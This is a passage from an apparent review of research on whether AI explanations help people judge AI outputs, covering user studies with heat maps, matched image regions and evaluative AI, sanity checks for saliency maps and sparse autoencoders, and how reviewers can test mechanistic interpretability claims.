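|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI verdicts accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.9 | 32 | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Heat maps significantly improved balanced accuracy in both experiments (p = .001 and p = .01), and neither group took longer with them. Nearly three-quarters of the factory workers given heat maps achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than the AI alone, while doing their ordinary job.

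Factory workers with heat maps were also much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the AI made so few mistakes. Its published accuracy implies that it missed 2 of the 28 defects and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 good boards. Workers without heat maps accepted 15 of 110 wrong verdicts, and workers with them accepted 4 of 130. These wrong verdicts all concerned the same five images.

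The radiologists improved for a different reason. They accepted more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, so their agreement was no better a sign that the AI was right. The rise for wrong verdicts may be due to chance. If all the judgements were independent, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 15. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so their gain came from healthy X-rays, where false alarms fell from about 32% to 23%.

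The difference may arise because the factory workers had a picture of a faultless board. They could compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on the good board and know within seconds whether a component was missing, whereas radiologists have no healthy version of the same patient's chest to compare. In a repeat of the factory task, people from Mechanical Turk gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy, almost as much as the workers, so the comparison seems to need little training.

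Senoner and colleagues point out that faults were more common in both experiments than in ordinary work. They also tested only visual inspection with heat maps, a task in which knowing where to look is a large part of finding the answer.

### Matching parts of bird photographs

Similar images made people worse at rejecting wrong bird names in the experiment with SHAP scores described earlier. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) found the same problem with plain similar images, and a way to reduce it. They built two image classifiers that divide each photograph into 49 squares and search their training images for matching squares. The five best matches determine how similar two images are. The classifiers then show those matches as boxes on the pictures, so a person can see whether a wing was matched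 to a wing or to a patch of sky.

About 355 lay people judged whether the AI had named birds correctly. Half of the names were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, and all but one group also saw images that supported the name.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.53 |
| Similar images | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.44 |
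| Matched squares, first classifier | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.71 |
| Matched squares, second classifier | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.85 |

These groups used different classifiers, which made different mistakes, so the explanations may not account for all the differences. A better comparison is with people who used the same two classifiers but did not see the boxes. The boxes raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.6% with one classifier and from 65.7% to 69.7% with the other, and both gains were significant.

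Matched squares made people more sceptical of both right and wrong names. Compared with the group that saw only the AI's confidence, users of the second classifier accepted 12.2 percentage points fewer wrong names and 3.9 points fewer right ones. By the break-even formula for arguments on both sides of an answer, this change improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 76% of the time. The bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time on ordinary test images. In everyday use, the explanation would therefore have reduced people's accuracy somewhat, even though it made their agreement more informative.

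With photographs of everyday objects and animals, the boxes made no significant difference. The group given no explanation was the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for the others. Nguyen and colleagues note that these were familiar categories. Someone who already recognizes a goat learns little from seeing how the AI compared it with other goats.

The paper also reports complementary performance, but this came from having the AI handle the images on which it was most confident and people judge the rest. On everyday images, this division beat the AI alone by 2.52 points without any explanation and by 2.53 points with matched squares.

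### The cost of checking an answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the argument is that a person checks if

$$q\,s\,B > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $s$ the chance that checking will reveal and correct a mistake, $B$ the value of a right answer, and $C$ the effort of checking. In the review task set by Bansal and colleagues, a right answer earned 5 cents and the AI was wrong 16% of the time. Leaving aside the bonuses, even a perfect check was worth only 0.8 cents.

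Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by having participants solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easier to check. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. The drawn path lowers $C$ and raises $s$ almost to 1.

A chart of feature scores doesn't help a reader check an AI's prediction. Suppose an AI predicts that someone has a high income, and the chart gives +6 for education and +4 for age. To check the prediction, a reader would have to know how much education and age ought to count for this person, which is what they would need to know to make the prediction themselves. The curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) have the same limitation, although they can show an expert that the model has learned something odd.

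The main argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that explanations improve decisions only when they allow people to verify the AI's answer. This agrees with the cost-benefit account about mazes but differs on whether more effort would help. If people neglect a chart because checking is too much work, paying them more should help, but studying the chart for longer won't help if it contains nothing that would reveal a mistake.

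People may also take an explanation as a sign of competence, much as a doctor who explains a diagnosis confidently may seem knowledgeable to a patient who cannot follow it. If so, the explanation's content would hardly matter, and a drawn path would make people accept wrong routes more often too.

| Account | Maze with the path drawn | Chart of feature scores | Higher pay for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
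| People weigh the effort of checking | Fewer wrong answers accepted, especially in hard mazes | Little change, because checking is no easier | More checking, and fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Explanations must allow verification | Fewer wrong answers accepted | No better judgement | Helps only if the explanation can reveal a mistake |
| Explanations signal competence | More answers accepted, right or wrong | More answers accepted, right or wrong | Little change in how people read the explanation |

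The maze result is evidence against the idea that explanations raise trust only by making the AI seem competent. So are the placebo studies, in which empty explanations did not clearly raise trust. Seeming competent may still contribute when people have no way to check the AI. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, explanations made people rely more on wrong answers about unfamiliar facts, but not when the explanation contradicted itself. Noticing the contradiction gave readers an easy way to check the answer.

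Most of the other results fit the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Factory workers could compare a highlighted spot with a good board. Beginners found bird names hard to check, and matched squares gave them something specific to compare, but people needed no such help with everyday objects. Reviews of beer and books were quick to check even without highlighting. Kaur and colleagues also start from the effort of looking further when they describe data scientists as satisficing, or settling for a plausible reading of a plot.

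Being able to check an explanation is not enough if it leads the reader to check the wrong thing. The dermatology physicians could check CORA's citations, but usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The radiologists may have had a similar problem. A heat map lets a reader look at a suspicious spot and dismiss a false alarm, but when the AI has overlooked a lesion, the map may draw attention to another part of the lung.

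A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because the explanation contains the whole solution and people can see the rules for judging it. Whether a loan applicant will repay depends on events that have not happened yet, so no explanation could let a bank employee verify the prediction, although an explanation could still show that the model had used the wrong income.

### Making people think before they accept

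If people accept an AI's recommendation without checking it because that is easier, a designer can make accepting it harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick decisions. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants received the AI's recommendation and explanation only on request or after a wait. This reduced overreliance compared with showing both immediately, but did not improve overall performance.

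The two findings are compatible. When there are several options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation may choose another wrong answer. On a yes/no question, people who reject more of the AI's wrong answers may also reject more of its right ones, as readers of two-sided explanations did. Their accuracy could then stay the same even though their approval had become better evidence that the AI was right.

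Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the forcing designs that reduced overreliance the most. As in the earlier meal study, choosing a design by questionnaire ratings would tend to favour a less effective one.

Other designs change what people see before they decide. Kornowicz cites a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without the recommendation made better decisions and learned more. In a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, people saw a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. In all other cases, they saw an explanation without a recommendation. This reduced overreliance, but it requires estimating how accurate the person is on each case.

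### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called evaluative AI. The system helps a person explore the likely options by giving the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. A doctor, for example, would decide which possible diseases to examine and when, and would see what points towards and away from each. Miller argues that people already reason this way, whereas a recommendation encourages them to look for reasons to agree with it. The language-model explanations in the exam study by Palod and colleagues also gave both sides, but they accompanied a specific answer.

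Kornowicz tested part of this proposal in October 2024 with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age, education and health, about each of four real people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The AI was a logistic regression model that was right in 15 of the 20 cases used. Its evidence was a set of SHAP scores, sorted by whether they raised or lowered the estimate, with a written version by the language model GPT-4o.

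Participants could earn up to £6 in bonuses for four good estimates, far more per decision than in most crowd experiments. The bonus depended on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person whose income was being estimated earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A participant who says 80% for a high earner scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

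| Help from the AI | Participants | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation with evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = .154, after a correction for multiple tests). The evaluative group had the worst average, and a simple estimate puts the gap between it and the recommendation group at 0.02 to 0.09. Picking out the best and worst of five groups after seeing the results exaggerates such a gap, so the evaluative approach may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. People who saw evidence alongside a recommendation took 16 seconds longer per estimate and were no more accurate.

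One reason may be that people did not use the evidence much. In the evaluative group, 63% opened both sides for all four people, usually opening the second within a few seconds of the first. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 in the groups with AI. Kornowicz suggests that people may have relied on the AI instead of thinking as much themselves, even when it gave no recommendation. They may also have had a good reason to neglect the evidence, which consisted of SHAP feature scores. Presenting a score as an argument for a high income, or sorting the scores into two columns, does not help anyone verify them.

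An earlier test by Le and colleagues, in 2024, had a better result. People classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Those who saw evidence for each option decided more accurately than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation, and took no longer. They could see some evidence from the start without asking for it, and six features are easier to weigh than 20. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and neither experiment tested the doctors or other experts for whom Miller intended the approach.

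### Dividing the cases between people and AI

Explanations, delays and lists of evidence all leave the person to judge every case. The alternative is to decide beforehand which parts the person handles and which the AI handles. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI model classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person, and passed the others to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess their patients, and accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited an AI's summaries, but people working alone did best.

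Three experiments are too few to establish a general advantage, but the 2026 results for generative AI are consistent with one. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = .005) and with better results relative to whichever of the two performed better alone (p = .031). These comparisons are as exploratory as the one for explanations.

A drawback of dividing the cases is that nobody checks the ones left to the AI, so its confident mistakes go through unseen. The benefit depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes and how well people do on the remaining cases. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people found the birds left to them difficult, and dividing the cases improved on the AI alone by an average of only 0.02 points.

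## Explanations of a network's internal workings

In most of the experiments so far, an explanation was supposed to help someone make a decision about, for example, a patient, a house price or a bird. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal effects, and the explanation is itself the goal. A researcher might claim that one neuron detects French text, or that a small group of components does addition. The readers, mostly other researchers, have to decide whether to accept that claim rather than an answer the network gave.

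It is harder to count how often people mistakenly accept an explanation of a network's internal workings. Automotive experts could tell the experimenters which verdicts on used cars were right, but nobody can do the same for explanations of what a neuron does. Researchers can, however, change the network and check whether the explanation changes as it should. Most of the evidence therefore comes from testing explanation methods, and very little comes from testing the people who read the explanations.

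### A chart of a chatbot's traits

Few user studies have tested explanations of a network's internal workings. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn describe their work in *Neural Transparency* (November 2025) as one of the first to put interpretability techniques into a tool for ordinary users. They cite one earlier interface, which showed users how a chatbot internally represented their demographics.

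Eighty Americans recruited through Prolific wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then talked to it for ten minutes. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. Before the conversation, 42 participants saw a circular chart predicting how strongly their chatbot would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

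The predictions came from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. To find a direction for empathy, the experimenters had the model answer questions under instructions to be caring and under instructions to be detached, then subtracted the average activations in the detached answers from those in the caring ones. Write $b$ for this difference and $a$ for the activations at the end of a participant's instructions. The empathy score is

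$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

which measures how far $a$ extends in the direction of $b$. The experimenters then rescaled each score against the most extreme instructions they could generate for that trait.

After the conversation, participants who had seen the chart reported more trust in the chatbot than those who had not (5.60 compared with 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = .042). But they revised their instructions no more often (1.64 versions on average, compared with 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

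The rise in trust is weak evidence. It was the only significant result among the paper's ten questionnaire comparisons. The group with the chart had already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change between questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). No group saw a chart with meaningless scores, so the study cannot separate the effect of the chart's content from the effect of having a chart.

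Participants predicted their chatbot's traits before seeing any scores, and their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the method reported. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But this comparison used the method's own scores as the "actual" values instead of measuring how the chatbots later behaved.

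The experimenters had checked the scores by having another language model write instructions that expressed each trait at one of five levels. The level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight pairs of traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Shorter instructions also produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote at length could appear to have overestimated a trait. Participants' predictions still correlated with the scores on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). Participants tended to rank the chatbots' empathy in a similar order to the scores, even though their estimates of how empathetic the chatbots were differed from the scores.

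One participant asked for honesty, saw a low honesty score on the chart, and then received false information from the chatbot. To find out whether low scores are reliable warnings, experimenters would have to compare the scores with what many chatbots say.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A simple way to check an explanation of a network is to randomize the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They used it again in their 2020 study of faulty image classifiers, where randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation.

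The gradient is an example of an explanation method that responds properly to changes in a model's weights. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so if the weights change from (3, −1) to (0.2, 0.5), the explanation changes with them.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, were also largely independent of the weights. Both methods alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that left the gradients unaltered were sensitive to randomization. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the original and new maps fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized.

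If a trained network and a random one would produce the same map, a researcher can't use that map to find out what the trained network learned. But whether the maps match also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with two objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. The maps of trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of random networks, even with Guided Backpropagation. In a photograph of a single object, any network's map may highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. A method that produces matching maps on one set of images may therefore still be informative on others.

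Passing the randomization test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights. They could still highlight the wrong region. Researchers sometimes conclude more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed a great deal after randomization, and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees.

### A pattern that depended on the text

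Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme did not hold across different collections of text.

Suppose a neuron responds both to questions and to medical vocabulary. The sentences that activate it most strongly will all be questions in a collection of forum posts with little medicine in it, and will all be medical in a collection of medical abstracts, which contain few questions. Two researchers who each studied one collection could both find a consistent pattern and be wrong about what the neuron does in general.

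Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text datasets, which cover only a small part of possible English. They recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets. Examining the original sentences more closely would not help, because the pattern in them is real.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such combinations. It approximates a layer's activations $x$ as

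$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction the autoencoder has learned and nearly all the amounts $z_j$ are zero for any given word. Each $j$ is a latent, often called a feature. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so language models usually write the descriptions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good descriptions show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and proceeded as follows:

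1. They ran a model over a large body of text and recorded the activations of one layer.
2. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these activations with only 32 active latents per word.
3. For 100 randomly chosen latents, they showed a larger language model the passages that activated the latent most and had it write a description.
4. They then gave the language model passages with some words marked, and measured how well it could use the description to tell which marks matched the latent's activity.
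5. They repeated the whole procedure on copies of the model with random weights.

In the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained network's. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random copies scored relatively poorly.

One latent from a fully random copy responded to the spelling "Stark" in Starkville, a town, Stark Raving Solutions, a company, and Tony Stark, the Marvel character. The network had learned nothing, but the language model made the latent sound like an abstract concept by describing it as representing people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

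Random networks can produce such latents because they process the same word in much the same way every time. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse mixture, $x = Dz$, in which $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is as sparse as before, so researchers can still look for it with an autoencoder. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which preserved or strengthened the sparse structure in Heap and colleagues' small simulations. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word received a new random vector every time it appeared. Without a consistent vector for each word, the description scores fell to about chance.

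Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activation that falls on word $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that responds only to "Stark" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight words. In trained networks the average entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the latents there represent more abstract things. In random networks the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Some latents in the trained network also had both a high entropy and a good description score, which was not the pattern in the random copies. The autoencoders had therefore found something extra in the trained network, and the average description score missed it.

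Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They cite two results that contrast with their own. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

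In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In the version that did best, each direction $d_j$ started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

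This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, because its activations have 2,304 dimensions. The restricted autoencoders could therefore learn a good deal. When the experimenters fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance the reconstruction explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Only the score for whether a single latent could identify a concept, such as a profession or a language, barely changed.

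The other experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives stronger evidence that good scores can mislead, because it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones each autoencoder recovered. In the simplest setting, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks.

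### Several accounts that fit the same network

Even a perfect score may not single out one account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

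$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network should state which steps the network uses and where they happen.

Researchers commonly look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. A circuit can have several interpretations because researchers must choose which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

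Researchers can instead start from a proposed algorithm and search for it in the network. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different ways.

The median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, but not to one.

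These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits may differ by a single connection, or a network may do the same calculation in two places, so that both explanations are partly right. The circuit test shows only whether a part of the network could compute XOR alone, not whether the whole network relies on that part. The networks were tiny, though Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently.

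Each account looks complete by itself, so a reader who sees one circuit with a perfect score has no reason to suspect that 84 others scored equally well. The dermatology physicians who judged CORA's citations could at least compare its answer with their own.

Whether it matters that an explanation of a network is illusory depends on what the explanation is for. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that searching a network for a proposed algorithm can produce an "interpretability illusion", because the researcher's intervention may activate a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux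 and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the method's explanations remain useful because they let people predict and control the model.

That is a good defence if the goal is prediction and control, and if researchers have tested both in the situations they care about. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model will behave in an untested situation, because two accounts can fit every test so far and still give different predictions for the next one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out. They also accept that a unique account may be unattainable, since physicists have long used two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions.

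### Statistical guarantees for neuron explanations

A narrower response is to work out how much data is needed to support a claim about a neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) studies methods that choose, from a list of candidate concepts such as "dog" or "water", the one that best matches a neuron's activity on a set of images. If the list is long, some concept may match well by luck.

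Their theorem limits this luck. If $C$ is the list of concepts, $n$ the number of images and accuracy the measure of the match, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured match is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 2.3 percentage points. The concept that the method chooses is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list.

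How useful this guarantee is depends on the measure. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of images, dogs appear in 5%, and 3% have both. The neuron agrees with "dog" on 96% of images. It also agrees with a concept that never appears on 95% of images, because the neuron is inactive on those images. The guarantee holds, but it cannot distinguish "dog" from a concept unrelated to the neuron. A better measure here is overlap, which is the share of images with a dog or an active neuron that have both. It is 43% for "dog" and zero for the absent concept. Only about 700 of the 10,000 images count towards the overlap, so the margin of error grows to about 9 points, which is still small enough to tell the two concepts apart.

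Yan and colleagues also propose a way to report several candidate concepts instead of one. They resample the original images 100 times, with replacement, identify the best concept for each sample, and list the most frequent concepts until the list covers at least 95 of the 100 results. A long list means that the neuron's explanation is unstable. In an image classifier, one popular method of labelling neurons gave much more stable results than another.

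The guarantee for this list assumes that the right concept is on it and matches the neuron better than any other candidate by a fixed margin. As an example of a dangerous mistake, Yan and colleagues describe a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If "hospital markings" is not on the list, the method cannot give the right answer, however many images it uses.

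The proof also treats the 100 samples as independent experiments, although they all come from the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, every sample will be too. The procedure could therefore report a stable explanation for a neuron like those in BERT whose apparent meaning changes only when researchers use a different dataset.

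## How to review an interpretability claim

An interpretability claim states how a model produces its behaviour, for example that one component of a language model makes it refuse harmful requests. Reviewers decide whether to believe such claims on behalf of a conference, their colleagues or a company that wants to use the result. The people in the user studies mostly judged a diagnosis, a price or an exam answer, so it takes an argument to get from them to reviewers:

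1. People who read a plausible explanation that they cannot easily check tend to accept more wrong AI outputs.
2. Reviewers of interpretability claims read plausible explanations, often cannot check them cheaply, and rarely learn whether they were right.
3. Reviewers therefore accept many false claims, and their approval is weak evidence that a claim is true.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Explanations from the fictional model Theta made people accept more wrong answers to difficult factual questions. But reasoning traces barely changed how often people accepted wrong exam answers, and bogus explanations of Eurovision predictions made people follow the AI less. These participants also used an explanation to judge an answer, whereas a reviewer judges the explanation itself. The law students in the bail experiment were closer to reviewers, because they judged a model from an account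 of its rules. Most of those given an account that left out race and gender would have deployed the model.

The second step mostly holds. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer who knows that a paper was accepted therefore learns what other reviewers thought of it, but little about whether its claims are true.

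The third step is the weakest. Reviewers have more time than crowd workers, relevant training and often the means to run tests. Their job is also to find faults, and how useful an explanation is depends on the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's formula to find apartments the model would misprice, although the same formula distracted people who were only trying to estimate a price. Training doesn't ensure that reviewers will find the faults, since data scientists with interpretability tools noticed only about one in four of those in the census data. Even if reviewers accept many false claims, their approval is still informative if they accept true ones much more often.

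### What is known about reviewers' mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often reviewers accept false interpretability claims. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Three of its authors, who had access to the code, used a checklist to review 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by an AI agent and 10 by people. They spent an average of 2.2 hours per piece and recorded 87 failures. An AI evaluator that could run the code found 67 of those failures and 51 others.

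If the experts were as likely to notice the problems the evaluator found as any others, they noticed roughly 57% of all problems (67 of every 118). The true figure could be higher, because the evaluator recorded a failure if any of its three runs reported one, so some of the 51 that the experts did not notice may be false alarms. It could also be lower, because the problems that both missed are probably the hardest to see. Many of these failures were missing files or code that would not run, which does not mean that a claim was false.

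When the AI evaluator could not see or run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, and it tended to report too many failures. This goes against the idea that readers approve a claim because it comes with a good story, though an AI reader may not behave like a human one.

Errors get past reviewers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers and flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The share with a potentially substantive mistake ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, depending on the venue. These figures cannot show how well reviewers tell good work from bad, because rejected papers were not checked in the same way.

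User studies in which explanations raise trust whether or not the AI is right give reviewers a reason to ask for evidence whose value doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. The studies don't establish how often reviewers themselves make mistakes.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer first has to settle what the claim means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three things that a researcher might claim about refusal:

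- certain activations predict whether the model will refuse;
- changing those activations changes how often it refuses;
- on one particular prompt that the model answered, changing them would have made it refuse.

A stronger claim needs stronger evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They attributed this to terms with no settled meaning, such as the verb "encodes", rather than to unreliable findings.

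Reviewers can next ask for predictions about new inputs, written down before anyone runs the test. A neuron in BERT seemed to mean different things in different collections of text, and some data scientists who saw a rearranged plot found a plausible story for whatever it showed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly weaken a claim that fails.

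Without a pass mark set in advance, researchers and critics can disagree about whether the same result supports a claim. For example, researchers had described one attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words, as a "previous-token head". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested it on 150 passages from a large text collection and found that the previous token (a word or part of a word) received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That could be counted as a failure, but it may still be far more often than for most heads.

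An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still describe the wrong mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. For example, two different formulas for XOR agree on every input, so no prediction about outputs could show which one a network uses.

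Reviewers should also ask what the same method finds in a copy of the model with random weights, because sparse autoencoders had good description scores on such copies. Even if the trained model scores better, the researcher may have misdescribed what the method found.

When an AI system writes the explanation, a reviewer can also scramble the evidence to check whether the system uses it. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The model turned out to have memorised a published account of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "John gave a drink to". They mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly scrambled ones, and its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent was therefore using the evidence, but it may also have drawn on memory when less of the mixture was scrambled.

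An explanation can look complete until someone offers another, so a reviewer should ask for the best rival explanation and for an experiment where the two predict different results. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. Comparing explanations also seemed to help people recognise false ones in the headline study. Suppose the observed result has a probability of 90% under the favoured explanation. If its probability is 80% under the rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by only 1.1, compared with 9 if its probability under the rival is 10%.

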